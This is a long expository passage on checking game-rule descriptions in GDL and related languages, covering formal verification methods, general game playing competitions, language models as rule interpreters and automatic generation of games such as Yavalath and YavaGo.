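GDL already restricts recursion, but only within a single state. Haufe and colleagues give an example of a forbidden rule:

`placedlast(selected(X)) :- placedlast(X)`

This rule would derive endlessly longer expressions from one fact. The restriction applies whenever a condition in a rule depends on the rule's own conclusion. Each argument of that condition must either contain no variables, also be an argument of the conclusion, or appear in another condition that does not depend on the conclusion.

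The rules for the tape get around this restriction because their growth happens between states, and the restriction does not treat `true` as depending on `next`. Bonnet and Saffidine's remedy is to add three rules to the description, just for the purpose of the check:

```
true(F) :- next(F)
true(F) :- init(F)
does(R, M) :- legal(R, M)
```

A description satisfies their *general recursion restriction* if this longer program satisfies the original restriction. The third tape rule now fails, because its condition is about `X` and its conclusion is about `incr(X)`. The ball game's step counter passes, because its numbers also appear in the `succ` facts, which are a fixed list. (This assumes that the argument in `step(M)` is `M`. If the whole expression `step(M)` counted as the argument, the restriction would forbid the ball game's counter too.)

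Under the new restriction, a game has only finitely many possible states, so a checker can in principle examine them all. The restriction limits game authors little in practice, since every syntactically correct game in a collection of more than 500 from past competitions satisfies it. But it rules out a faithful description of all of Magic, because it makes the outcome of every position decidable, and some Magic positions have undecidable outcomes.

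A finite search can still take far too long. Bonnet and Saffidine work out how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether a given player can force a win. Each problem in the table is among the hardest in its class. The first four rows assume the general recursion restriction.

| Further restrictions | One player | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| Few variables, and nearly all facts are one-way | NP | PSPACE |
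| Few variables | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Nearly all facts are one-way | NEXPTIME | EXPSPACE |
| None | EXPSPACE | 2EXPTIME |
| No general recursion restriction | Undecidable | Undecidable |

A one-way fact either stays true once it is true or stays false once it is false. The marks in tic-tac-toe are one-way, but the fact that records whose turn it is changes every turn. "Few" variables means that their number stays below a fixed limit as the games get larger, and "nearly all" means that the number of exceptions does.

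Problems in NP have solutions that a computer can check quickly. PSPACE allows memory that grows polynomially with the length of the description, and EXPTIME allows time that grows exponentially. NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE are the exponential counterparts of NP and PSPACE, and 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time. The easiest case is in NP because the shortest win needs at most about twice as many moves as there are facts, so a guessed winning sequence can be written down and checked quickly.

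The results show how much harder each language feature can make checking. Some games are still easy to check, and the ball game is trivial because it has only 16 possible plays.

### Proof by induction

Haufe and colleagues avoid searching the game altogether for properties that concern one state or a few successive states. They prove such properties by induction, in two parts:

1. The property holds in the initial state.
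2. If it holds in a state, it still holds after any legal moves.

For each part, they use *answer set programming*, a kind of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy given rules. Here the solver looks for a counterexample, such as a state where the property holds and a legal move after which it no longer does. If neither part has a counterexample, the property holds throughout the game, however many states there are.

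The property "the ball is in exactly one place" holds at the start, when the ball is on the floor, and every move preserves it. If the robot grabs the ball, the ball is only in the hand. If the robot drops it, the ball is only in the bin. If the robot waits, the ball stays where it was. This argument covers the whole game, and would also cover a version with a million steps.

Checking this property also reveals both persistence errors described earlier, which the well-formedness conditions don't catch. If the persistence rule is missing, the solver finds a counterexample in which the robot waits. If the rule lacks its condition about waiting, the solver finds one in which the robot grabs the ball.

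Induction can fail to prove a true property. For example, the ball can never be in the bin at step 2, because the robot needs two moves to put it there. But the solver also checks a state at step 1 in which the robot already holds the ball, and dropping it from there breaks the property. That state never occurs in play, but the property doesn't exclude it. The author has to prove a stronger property, which adds that at step 1 the ball is on the floor and nowhere else.

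This method generally cannot establish whether a player can force a win, because that depends on large parts of the game tree. General game-playing programs use simpler properties to guide their play. Haufe and colleagues note that successful programs at the time tested these properties in random matches and relied on any that no match had violated, without proving them.

### What players know

According to Sadanand, a well-formed description of a game with hidden information must also let the players know which moves are legal, whether the game has ended, and who has won. Without its `sees` rule, the ball game with a bouncing ball breaks the last requirement. The robot always knows its legal moves, but after a final drop it cannot tell whether it has earned 100 or 0.

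In *Model Checking for Reasoning about Incomplete Information Games*, Huang, Ruan and Thielscher checked such conditions with MCK, a model checker for statements about time and knowledge. They tested four games from a public repository. For the Monty Hall game, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, each check took less than a second. For a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, it took over six hours to check whether the players always know that the game has ended.

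The checker also found that Meier, a dice game from the repository, does not always terminate, which the researchers call somewhat surprising. The check took about six seconds because they had combined groups of true-or-false variables into single variables with several values. With most of these variables left separate, the same check took more than two hours.

Checking what players can achieve requires more than reasoning about what they know. *Verification of General Games with Imperfect Information using Strategy Logic* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2024) translates GDL-II games into models for a logic that can name players' strategies and compare them. The logic can express that a *Nash equilibrium* exists, which is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone.

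One example is a game for two players who see only their own moves. If x goes left, the game ends after o's reply, but if x goes right, x gets another move. The checker confirmed that x can guarantee 7 points but not 8, and that the game has an equilibrium in which both players get 8. It also found a flaw, which is that o cannot tell after replying whether the game is over, because o did not see x's move.

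The method works only for small games so far. In a number-guessing game, the player learns after each guess whether the hidden number is higher or lower. The checker took about 14 seconds to prove that three guesses are enough for the numbers 1 to 7. Anyone can see that four guesses are enough for 1 to 8 by halving the range each time, but the checker ran out of memory trying to prove it.

The checker also assumes that players remember only a limited number of past moves and observations. For a game of known length, the researchers can set this limit high enough to give players perfect memory, but this makes the model larger.

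### Forced wins within a fixed number of moves

Another way to save effort is to ask only about the next few moves. He, Saffidine and Thielscher, in *Verification of General Games with QBF Solvers*, presented a method for this in 2025. They define "player p can force a win within n moves" step by step:

win(p, 0) ≡ goal(p, 100) ∧ terminal
win(p, n) ≡ win(p, 0) ∨ ⟨⟨p⟩⟩ X win(p, n − 1)

Here X means "after the next move". So p can force a win within n moves if p has already won, or if p has a move that, whatever the others do at the same time, leaves p able to force a win within n − 1 moves.

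In full, this is "there is a move for me such that for every reply there is a move for me such that…". A *quantified Boolean formula* (QBF) has the same form, with true-or-false variables in place of moves, and general-purpose QBF solvers exist. For games without variables, checking properties of this kind is PSPACE-complete, while checking ATL properties is EXPTIME-complete.

The researchers compared one such solver with ordinary game-tree search on a laptop, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. The solver took under four minutes to show that the first player in Connect Four on a 5×5 board cannot force a win within 21 moves. A search that stored positions it had already examined took over ten minutes, and a plain search did not finish within the limit. But on a small version of Dots and Boxes, the search with stored positions took 18 seconds, while the solver took almost ten minutes.

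An author can check termination in the same way, by asking whether every play ends within n moves. If the answer is no, the game might go on forever or might only need more moves, so the author still needs some idea of how long the game should last.

### A property can be wrong too

All these methods check only the properties that somebody has written down, and the well-formedness conditions are weak. If whoever wrote the ball game swaps the two payoffs, the robot earns 100 for keeping the ball out of the bin. The game is still well-formed because it always ends, the robot always has a move, and the robot can win, now in 9 of the 16 plays instead of 7.

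An author can add properties that are closer to the intention, but each property is another specification and may contain its own errors. If the author checks only that the ball is never in two places, a game in which the ball vanishes will pass. Checking that an object is always in exactly one place would wrongly reject Schiffel and Thielscher's chase game, where the fugitive is supposed to disappear from the grid after escaping.

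Published properties can also have gaps. For winnability, Ruan et al. and Huang et al. check whether a player's goal value can reach 100, but don't require the game to be over at that point. This makes no difference in tic-tac-toe, because completing a line ends the game.

The difference would matter in a ball game that has no persistence rule and ends at `step(4)`, after three moves. If the robot grabs the ball and drops it in the bin, the robot's value is 100 after two moves, but it has to move once more. Grabbing takes the ball out of the bin, and waiting makes the ball vanish. No play ends with a value of 100, yet the game passes the check. It would fail the test in the 2025 paper, which requires `goal(p, 100)` and `terminal` to be true together.

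A property can also hold only because the situation it describes never occurs. "Whenever the game is over, every player knows it" is true of a game that never ends, so an author who checked only that property would miss the more serious fault that the game cannot finish.

Writing properties is still useful because the author states the same intention twice. If the two statements disagree, at least one is wrong. This works best when a different person writes the property, or when the property describes the game in different terms. An author who misremembers how a chess knight moves will probably make the same mistake in the rules and in the property.

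One way to get a fresh description is to ask about plays that nobody would want. The ball game's designer could ask whether the robot can earn 100 in a play where it takes the ball back out of the bin. The checker would find such a play, which is grab, drop, grab, drop. This play is harmless if the designer only wants the ball in the bin at the end, but the rules need to change if the ball was supposed to stay in the bin once it was there.

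## Programs that play from the rules alone

Starting in 2005, Stanford's logic group ran general game playing competitions in which programs received the rules of unfamiliar games and had to play them without human help. A program could work out only which moves were legal and which endings scored highest. It had no way to check what the author of the rules had meant.

### A match

A program called the game manager runs each match and keeps the official state of the game. It sends the players three kinds of message.

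| Message | Contents | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The player's role, the full rules in GDL and two time limits | Ready |
| Play | The moves that all players made on the previous step | A legal move |
| Stop | The final moves | Done |

Players typically have 30 to 120 seconds to study the rules and 5 to 30 seconds to choose each move, according to *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (Stephenson, Piette and colleagues, 2019). *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* (Kowalski and Szykuła, 2020) reports that players usually replied a few seconds early to allow for network delays. Entrants could use any hardware, so a program running on a laptop might play against one running on a cluster of computers.

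The manager sends moves but never the state, which each player must compute from the rules. A player that misapplies one rule will soon be working from a different position than its opponent. The manager checks every move against the official state and replaces late or illegal replies with a random legal move. This is more lenient than DeepMind's experiments with code world models, in which a player forfeited the game by trying an illegal move.

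When the game ends, the manager reads each player's `goal` value from the final state. In the playoffs, two programs typically played three games, and the one that did better overall advanced. Genesereth and Björnsson mention games such as checkers on a cylindrical board and tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. Some games were not zero-sum, so both players could do well. The GDL rules gave each player's payoffs but not how the tournament compared players. A program that maximised its own payoff might therefore choose a different move from one that maximised its chance of advancing.

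Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone (2006), who entered the 2005 competition, report in *Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player* that its organisers scrambled the names in the rules to deny players "lexical clues". In their example, the facts that define a counting order might appear as `(tcsh pico cpio)`, `(tcsh cpio grep)` and so on. A program can still recognise the sequence without understanding the names, because the last name in each fact is the second name in the next.

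### Evaluation functions

Most games are too large to search to the end, so a program needs an *evaluation function*, which estimates how good an unfinished position is. Chess programmers can write one in advance, but a general game-playing program has to construct its own after it receives the rules.

Kuhlmann and colleagues' program began by looking for familiar patterns in the rules. One of its templates describes a counter, and this line from the ball game fits it exactly:

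`next(step(N)) :- true(step(M)) & succ(M, N)`

The program also treated any state fact with three arguments as a possible board. In tic-tac-toe, `cell(Row, Col, Who)` has two arguments for the place and one for its contents. The program tested each guess in random practice games and rejected a board if a cell ever held two things at once. It then derived features from the boards it had found, such as the positions of pieces, the distances between them and the number of markers of each type. A correct feature can still be useless, as with the number of crosses in tic-tac-toe, which depends only on how many moves the players have made and doesn't show who is ahead.

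Other early players used features that apply even to games without a board, such as *mobility*, the number of legal moves a player has, and *inverse mobility*, which rewards leaving the opponent few moves. Cluneplayer, the winner in 2005, played practice games during the start clock and used the results to set each feature's weight.

This method failed badly in the final game of the 2006 competition. According to Genesereth and Björnsson, Cluneplayer had given great weight to inverse mobility, which means leaving the opponent few legal moves. The game was a variant of checkers with forced captures, so offering a piece left the opponent with very few legal moves. Cluneplayer therefore kept giving its pieces away, mostly with no chance to recapture.

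The payoffs in the rules were correct, but Cluneplayer could not search far enough to reach them. It relied instead on a measure of success it had constructed itself, which was wrong for this game. Rewriting the payoffs would not have prevented the loss.

### Random games to the end

CadiaPlayer, which won in 2007, 2008 and 2012, instead used *Monte Carlo tree search*. This method plays many partly random games from the current position to the end and averages their payoffs, so it can work without an evaluation function.

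In the ball game, the robot can begin by grabbing the ball or by waiting. Of the eight ways to continue after grabbing, four end with 100 points, so random play averages 50. After waiting, only three of the eight end with 100 points, so the average is 37.5. The search therefore favours grabbing at first, although a robot that plays well can still win after waiting once.

Opponents do not move at random, so plain averages can mislead. The search corrects for this by spending more of its simulations on moves that have done well. A standard rule is to try the move m that has the highest value of

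Q(s, m) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s, m) )

where Q(s, m) is the average payoff so far after making move m in state s, N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through s, and N(s, m) is the number in which the program tried m. The second term is large for moves that the program has seldom tried, and the constant C sets how much this matters. As good moves receive more simulations, the averages come closer to the results of good play. Genesereth and Björnsson call the effect on playing strength dramatic, and by 2013 almost every general player used some version of the method.

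Suppose the robot has already put the ball in the bin and has two moves left. Random play averages 50 whether the robot waits or grabs the ball, and either move can still lead to 100. A player using this method has no reason to prefer leaving the ball alone, and may well take it out and drop it in again. The rules give both plays the same payoff, though a person who wanted the ball in the bin would find the second one odd.

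### Rules as circuits

More simulations usually mean better play, so programmers worked on making GDL run faster. The first published compiler, in 2009, translated game rules into C++. Later programs also used *propositional networks*, which represent the rules as a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates. The circuit takes the current facts and the players' chosen moves as inputs, and outputs the next state, the legal moves, the payoffs and whether the game is over.

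In the ball game, the ball will be in the bin if the robot drops it, or if the robot waits and the ball is already there. This part of the network needs one "or" gate and one "and" gate. The program now just passes signals through the gates instead of searching for rules that apply.

Kowalski and Szykuła report 45 random games of chess a second with a propositional network. Piette and colleagues measured about 17 seconds a game because they used a slow interpreter, although a version of chess that ran well as a network was available. The two tests also used different hardware.

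The way an author divides up a move can affect speed as much as the choice of interpreter. In Amazons, a player moves a piece and then shoots an arrow from its new square. A network built from rules that treat this as a single move played 4 random games a second, while one built from rules that split it into two steps played 365. Most people would call these the same game, but a program that relies on simulations would probably play much better with the second set of rules.

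According to *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026), the 2016 winner, WoodStock, instead chose moves by constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that meet a set of logical conditions. It also detected symmetries, which can save a program from analysing equivalent positions separately. The organisers suspended the series after 2016.

### Contests without readable rules

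The General Video Game AI competition, which started in 2014, uses games written in VGDL, but Stephenson and colleagues explain that the competing programs never see the VGDL rules. The programs receive the current state and must act every 40 milliseconds. In the planning tracks they can simulate the results of their actions, while in the learning track they must learn how the game works by playing it.

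A program that can only simulate a game learns about a rule only when a simulation triggers it. A GDL player can find a rare winning condition by reading the payoff rules, even if that condition has never come up in a practice game. Stephenson and colleagues proposed that their planned contests give programs the written rules in some tracks, a simulator in others, and neither in the hardest.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go, is general in a narrower sense. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that people had to design its input and output layers by hand for each game, whereas general game players derive everything from the rules.

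### No repairs from common sense

The Stanford format was meant to test a program's own analysis, so it removed the clues that people use to guess what an author wanted. This made programs play less well. Kowalski and Szykuła tested a simple program, written for a language with built-in boards and pieces, against GDL players on four chess-like games. The GDL players included the 2014 champion, Sancho. The simple program won several of the tests easily, although the programs ran on different hardware. It could estimate the value of each piece, while the GDL players first had to work out from the rules that the game had pieces.

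Because a program receives only the rules, it will also act on a mistake in the payoffs. Kuhlmann and colleagues' program classified another player as a teammate if the two received the same payoff in every practice game. Suppose the rules for tic-tac-toe mistakenly gave both players a payoff of 100 for any completed line. The program would then plan as if its opponent would help it complete a line. A person who recognised the game would suspect an error, but the program would have only the rules, which describe a cooperative game.

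General players contain some common sense about games, such as the idea that having many legal moves is good. They use it to pursue the payoffs but don't check whether the payoffs are correct. This common sense can be wrong even as a guide to pursuing the payoffs, as Cluneplayer showed.

### Faults that survived play

Play can expose a faulty description, as it did at the 2006 competition. But since players follow whatever rules they are given, a fault that leaves the game playable can last a long time. Kowalski and Szykuła found a subtle bug in every existing GDL version of Amazons, a game that researchers had used in many experiments. They add that errors occur in all general game systems and sometimes go unnoticed for years.

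They recommend two automatic tests. The first counts all the legal sequences of moves up to a fixed length. The second plays random games and records averages, such as the payoff and the number of moves. Applied to three versions of the ball game, the tests would give these results:

| Version | Sequences of 1, 2, 3 and 4 moves | Average payoff in random play |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 43.75 |
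| Persistence rule missing | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6.25 |
| Payoffs swapped | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 56.25 |

The first test catches the missing rule but not the swapped payoffs, and the second catches both. However, the counts are only useful if somebody knows the correct values. Researchers have published these for chess, but for a new game there is nothing to compare with. For Amazons, comparing the existing GDL versions with one another might not have helped, because all of them contained the bug.

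Even for old games, it can be hard to say which rules are correct. Kowalski and Szykuła re-examined Piette and colleagues' comparison of Ludii and Regular Boardgames and found that only 5 of 14 games had fully equivalent rules in both systems. Matching the rules more closely reversed the overall conclusion about which system was faster.

### Language models as interpreters

Świechowski and colleagues gave four language models the raw GDL rules of 35 games and compared their answers with those of a GDL interpreter. The four tasks required the models only to apply the rules, not to play well. An answer counted as an exact match only if it contained every correct fact or move and nothing else. The table gives the average percentage of exact matches for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

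| Task | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the next state, from the current state and the moves | 95.6 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 31.3 |
| List all legal moves | 83.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 14.1 |
| Give the state after five given moves from the start | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Choose five legal moves and give the resulting state | 65.3 | 46.9 | 34.7 | 9.6 |

These models are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones would probably do better. Exact matching is also strict. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists of legal moves overlapped with the correct lists by 78% on average, but only 15% of its lists were exactly right. In a game called battlebrushes, the model repeatedly found the right facts but lost credit for misplaced brackets.

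Errors accumulating over five moves explain only part of the drop from the first task to the third. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 86.3% even when the models had to predict just one move from the start of the game. In a small version of checkers, it gave every next state correctly when it received the current state, but none when it had to begin from the initial state in the rules.

The rules of that game probably explain this result. The initial state lists both black and white squares, but the rules for the next state preserve only the black ones, so the white squares disappear after the first move. Świechowski and colleagues found that the models often kept them. This is wrong because a fact is lost unless a rule preserves it, just as a ball without a persistence rule is no longer in the bin. The omission from the rules is harmless, since nothing ever happens on a white square, and a person would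 keep the white squares too.

The models also invented rules. In battlebrushes, where players can move only in four directions, they sometimes proposed diagonal moves that no rule allows.

### Reading the rules or guessing the game

Świechowski and colleagues repeated the five-move task with scrambled names. An interpreter would score 100% in every row of this table, because the games are logically the same.

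| Names in the rules | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Random strings, such as `AoinIj6` | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Numbered terms, such as `term12` | 58.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated words, such as `openvessel` | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro still got most answers right when the names were random strings, so it must have relied largely on the rules. Its nine-point drop was not statistically significant. GPT-OSS, however, lost about four fifths of its exact matches, which does not fit Świechowski and colleagues' description of the overall decline as mild.

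Meaningful names might just make it easier to keep track of many symbols, or they might let a model fill in what usually happens in such a game. The unrelated words give some evidence that meaning matters. If names served only as labels, these words should have worked about as well as random strings, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS did significantly worse with them. This evidence is fairly weak, though, because it is hard to know how misleading a label like `openvessel` is.

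Games whose rules differ from what their names suggest are a more direct test. Examples are the vanishing white squares and the trading game described earlier, `farmers`, in which the models silently restored goods that the rules made a player lose. The models did not always do this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave the exact next state in 95% of its one-step tests on that game.

None of the four tasks involved payoffs. The 35 games include a "suicide" version of Connect Four, in which completing a line loses. Its legal moves and next states can be the same as in the ordinary game, so a model could do well on all four tasks even if it ignored the reversed aim. Researchers would have to ask the model for `goal` values or let it play to find out whether it would pursue the stated payoff or the usual one.

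When Świechowski and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether the rules of `farmers` contained mistakes, it identified the missing rules. An author could therefore use a language model to look for likely errors and an ordinary interpreter to run the game, so that no correction takes effect until the author approves it. The model would need the original names, because with scrambled names it would have little reason to think that buying one thing should not make another disappear.

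## Generating game rules automatically

A program that can play any game from its rules can also test rules that another program has just made up. Most systems that invent games work in a loop:

1. Propose new rules, usually by changing existing ones.
2. Reject rules that do not run.
3. Let programs play the rest.
4. Score each game from the record of play.
5. Keep the best games, vary them and repeat.

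The fourth step requires a program that scores good games highly. That program is a reward specification, and the search moves towards whatever gets a high score, even if nobody would want to play it. *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL* identifies judging a game's quality automatically as the difficulty that sets games apart from other things computers design. An engineer can test a computer-designed aircraft wing in a wind tunnel, but no such test exists for a game.

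Suppose the search changes `square 3` to `square 4` in the Ludii version of tic-tac-toe and leaves `Line 3` alone. The new game is well-formed because it runs, always ends and can be won by either player. But the first player can force a win with the third mark by starting in the middle and then making a pair with both ends open. A few games between competent programs would reveal this. *Rules and mechanics*, by Nelson, Togelius and colleagues, describes an early system that tested games by playing them. Hom and Marks used Zillions of Games to play new chess variants and rejected those where one side won too often.

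### How Ludi judged a game

Cameron Browne's Ludi, the predecessor of Ludii, produced the first computer-invented board games to reach the market. It stores each game as a tree in which every bracketed expression is a branch. To make a new game, it picks two fairly good ones, replaces a branch of one with a branch of the other, and may also make a random change. It discards the new game if the rules are invalid, the game runs too slowly, too many matches end in a draw, or the game is too similar to one it already has.

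Ludi can take 57 measurements of a game, of three kinds:

- *Intrinsic* measures depend only on the text of the rules.
- *Playability* measures depend on the results when Ludi plays against itself, such as how often games end in a draw.
- *Quality* measures depend on how each game unfolds. One of them, drama, is high when the eventual winner spends several moves in a losing position before recovering.

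To find out which measures mattered, Browne compared them with people's rankings of a set of test games. None of the intrinsic measures, which are based on the rules alone, helped predict whether people would like a game. Four playability measures were good at identifying bad games, so Ludi uses them to filter out games that are usually drawn, favour one player, give a serious advantage to whoever moves first or second, or are too long or too short. Games that pass the filter go on to the quality measures, which Nelson and colleagues call more subtle but less reliable. With 57 candidate measures, about three would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so some that seemed to match people's rankings may have done so by accident.

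Drama also depends on Ludi's estimate of who is ahead. If that estimate is wrong, a player who was winning all along will seem to have come from behind. A game that Ludi plays badly could therefore look more exciting than it is.

Ludi started with 79 existing games, according to Browne's *Evolutionary Game Design*. In a week, it evolved 1,389 new games, of which 19 (1.4%) were playable. In an award entry for the same work, Browne writes that the filter removed about 98% of the games, which roughly agrees. The Spanish publisher Nestorgames released two of the surviving games.

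### Yavalath

The better known of the two is Yavalath. Its program is only a few lines long. It names the game and its two players, sets up a hexagonal board with five cells along each side, and gives two conditions for ending the game:

`(All win (in-a-row 4)) (All lose (in-a-row 3))`

Players take turns placing a piece on a board of 61 hexagons. Four in a row wins, but three in a row loses. Every line of four contains a line of three, and the code does not specify which condition takes priority. *Yavalath* (Browne, 2011) resolves this in its prose rules, under which three in a row loses unless the same move also makes four.

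The losing condition changes how people play. A player who builds a line of four from one end loses on reaching three, so players have to leave a gap, as in `XX_X`, and fill it last. The opponent must block the gap, but loses if the blocking piece completes a line of three of their own. Good players win by forcing a series of such blocks.

Ludi generated Yavalath in November 2007, and Nestorgames published it in July 2009. By August 2011, it ranked 99th of 4,365 abstract games on the website BoardGameGeek, above backgammon and checkers. As Browne points out, this only means that people who had tried Yavalath rated it highly, and far more people play the other two.

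Also in 2011, the publisher's owner, Nestor Romeral Andrès, found that the first player can always win by forming a small triangle with the first three pieces. No human player had noticed this in hundreds or possibly thousands of games, and Ludi's play was too weak to find it. Browne writes that Ludi's failure to find it was "possibly just as well", because Ludi would otherwise have rejected its best-known game as unfair. In practice, a swap rule solves the problem. After the first move, the second player may take over the first player's colour, so an opening that is too strong helps the opponent.

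Stronger test players would not always make the filter better. If a finite two-player game has no chance or hidden information, perfect players always get the same result, which is a win for the first player, a win for the second or a draw. A guaranteed win for either player is unfair and a guaranteed draw is indecisive, so a filter that required games to be both fair and decisive would reject all such games if its test players were perfect. Browne (2022) therefore warns against perfect play in *Measuring Games*, a talk on evaluating reconstructed historical games, and suggests that even strong play may be undesirable.

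Ludi and its human testers both ranked the other published game, Ndengrod, first. Players try to get five in a row and can capture surrounded pieces, as in Go. Nestorgames renamed it Pentalath and moved it to Yavalath's board so that the two games could share a box. Players later found that it works better on the board Ludi had chosen.

Ludi also came close to rediscovering an excellent game. In Lammothm, players capture as in Go and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Its rules include the attribute `i-nbors`, which lets pieces connect diagonally and nearly ruins the game. Without this attribute, Lammothm would be Gonnect, which Nelson and colleagues rank among the best connection games. Ludi's score for Lammothm did not indicate that such a small change would make the game much better.

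### GAVEL: a language model as the source of changes

Random changes to a program usually break it. *GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model, CodeLlama-13b, to make the changes. The model was trained on 574 Ludii games to fill in a single missing bracketed expression from the code on either side. During the search, it does the same for games it has not seen, so its answer usually fits the surrounding rules but differs from the original.

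The search uses MAP-Elites, as Davidson and colleagues' generator does. It sorts games into 1,600 cells according to Ludii's list of game concepts, such as particular kinds of capture, and keeps the highest-scoring game in each. A game that does not compile scores −3, and one that compiles but cannot start scores −2. A game scores −1 if it is very one-sided in random play or rarely offers a choice of moves. All other games score between 0.01 and 1, based on the harmonic mean of six measures.

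The harmonic mean of six numbers is 6 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so one very low value makes the whole score low. Todd and colleagues chose it to penalise games that fail badly in one respect. The table gives this mean for tic-tac-toe between good players and for Last Chance Saloon, a game from Browne's talk in which players fill a board (four by four here) and then roll a die to decide the winner.

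| Measure | Tic-tac-toe | Last Chance Saloon |
|---|---|---|
| Balance: the players win equally often | 1 | 1 |
| Decisiveness: share of games without a draw | 0.01 | 1 |
| Completion: share of games that reach an end | 1 | 1 |
| Agency: share of turns with a choice of moves | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Coverage: share of the board that players use | 1 | 1 |
| Strategic depth: how often a search program beats a random one | about 0.9 | 0.5 |
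| Harmonic mean | 0.06 | 0.85 |

This formula scores a lottery much higher than tic-tac-toe because of how it measures strategic depth. A game in which skill makes no difference should get 0 for depth, but a lottery gets credit because a search program beats a random player half the time. Rescaling the measure so that a 50% win rate counts as 0 would reduce the lottery's overall score to about 0.06 as well, since GAVEL raises any measure below 0.01 to 0.01.

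Todd and colleagues ran the search three times, starting from 14 games and trying 4,500 changes each time. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o for the same number of variations.

| Average per run | GAVEL | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with a playable game | 118 | 85 |
| Cells with a game scoring above 0.5 | 107 | 81 |
| The same, counting only cells that contain no existing Ludii game | 22 | 15 |

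The difference in the last row was not statistically significant. The numbers also measure only whether the games satisfy the formula, which Todd and colleagues call far from sufficient evidence that a game is interesting. They therefore asked experts who knew the Ludii collection to try promising games. The experts singled out a few, including YavaGo, a descendant of Yavalath. In YavaGo, five in a row wins, four loses, and players can capture as in Go.

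### Language models that write whole games

Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, wanted new games for testing language models. OpenAI's o1 wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two players and then a Python program for each, at a total cost of $1,162. The researchers trained players for these games by reinforcement learning and applied four filters:

- A keyword filter removed games with an enormous number of possible moves.
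- An execution filter removed programs that crashed or did not provide the required functions.
- A time limit removed games that lasted more than 100 moves or an hour and a half, often because the code for detecting a win was wrong.
- A skill filter kept only games in which one trained player beat another more than 80% of the time.

The filters kept 126 of the 1,000 games for the benchmark, gg-bench. When GPT-4o wrote the games, only 10 of 1,000 passed, and 8 of those were nearly identical to tic-tac-toe. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably write far fewer broken games.

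The filters also changed the mix of games. Combat games fell from 31% of the collection to 9%, while number games rose from 20% to 37%. Verma and colleagues suggest that winning and losing are harder to program in combat games. A filter for working code can therefore unintentionally favor simple ideas.

The skill filter might also let through games of pure chance. Verma and colleagues saved four versions of each trained player and compared every pair "across six matches". If that means six games per pair, then in a game of pure chance there is a 77% probability that one version would win at least five of the six games in at least one pair. Playing more games per pair would make such lopsided results rare.

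None of the four filters tests whether the first player has an advantage. In Isolation, one of the games that passed, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13 and may not claim a square next to one already taken. A player who cannot move loses. The first player can always win by claiming the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves. The code may still be correct, and a trained player may still beat a weaker one, so the game passes.

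The researchers checked ten of the 126 programs by hand against their rulebooks and found all ten correct, apart from some built-in limits on numbers. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the other programs are correct, because if one program in ten were wrong, a sample of ten would still contain no errors about a third of the time.

### Puzzles that are hard because they are broken

PuzzleScript is a language for turn-based puzzles on a grid, such as pushing crates onto targets. Lim and Harrell built an early system that solved PuzzleScript games and generated new ones, described in *An Approach to General Videogame Evaluation and Automatic Generation*. *ScriptDoctor* (Earle, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write complete games, including the levels. The system gives the model up to ten attempts. After each attempt, it returns any compiler errors and the results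 of a search for solutions that examines up to a million positions per level. A game succeeds if it compiles and every level has a solution of more than ten moves.

| Model | Compiles | At least one level has a solution longer than one move | Every level has a solution longer than ten moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 40% | 7% |
| o1 | 87% | 67% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 93% | 47% | 20% |

The samples were small. Earle and colleagues give ten games per model, although the percentages fit fifteen.

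The minimum of ten moves was meant to exclude trivial levels. But when the system prompted the models for more complex solutions, they often only added a few rows to the level or scattered obstacles around it. The requirement also allows an empty corridor twelve squares long, yet excludes many good human-made puzzles because their solutions are short.

Earle and colleagues also measured complexity by the number of positions the search examined before finding a solution. They found that the most complex games tended to be complex despite their broken rules, or even because of them. In one game by GPT-4o, the player moves two characters at once, one of them a wizard who teleports through some walls and destroys others without moving. In the solution the search found, the wizard stands still destroying walls while the second character moves into position, and one last step then takes both to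 their targets. A puzzle by o1 that the researchers describe as tricky but sensible took the search only 1,006 steps, compared with an average of 22,771 for o1's games.

A solver searches only for a sequence of moves that ends in a win, whether or not the rules make sense. Confusing rules make that sequence harder to find, which raises the score, but they would also make a person give up. Earle and colleagues suggest showing a vision-language model images of the moments when particular rules applied, so that it could compare the rules' effects with what the game's author intended.

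### Which filter catches which failure

| Failure | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The game crashes or never ends | Faulty code for detecting a win | Running it with a time limit |
| Skill makes no difference | Last Chance Saloon | Long matches between strong and weak players |
| A rule never applies | Dice that nobody rolls | Playing with and without the rule |
| The first player can always win | Isolation, or Yavalath without the swap rule | Self-play, if the programs find the winning moves |
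| A bad game gets a high score | The wizard who destroys walls | People playing the game |

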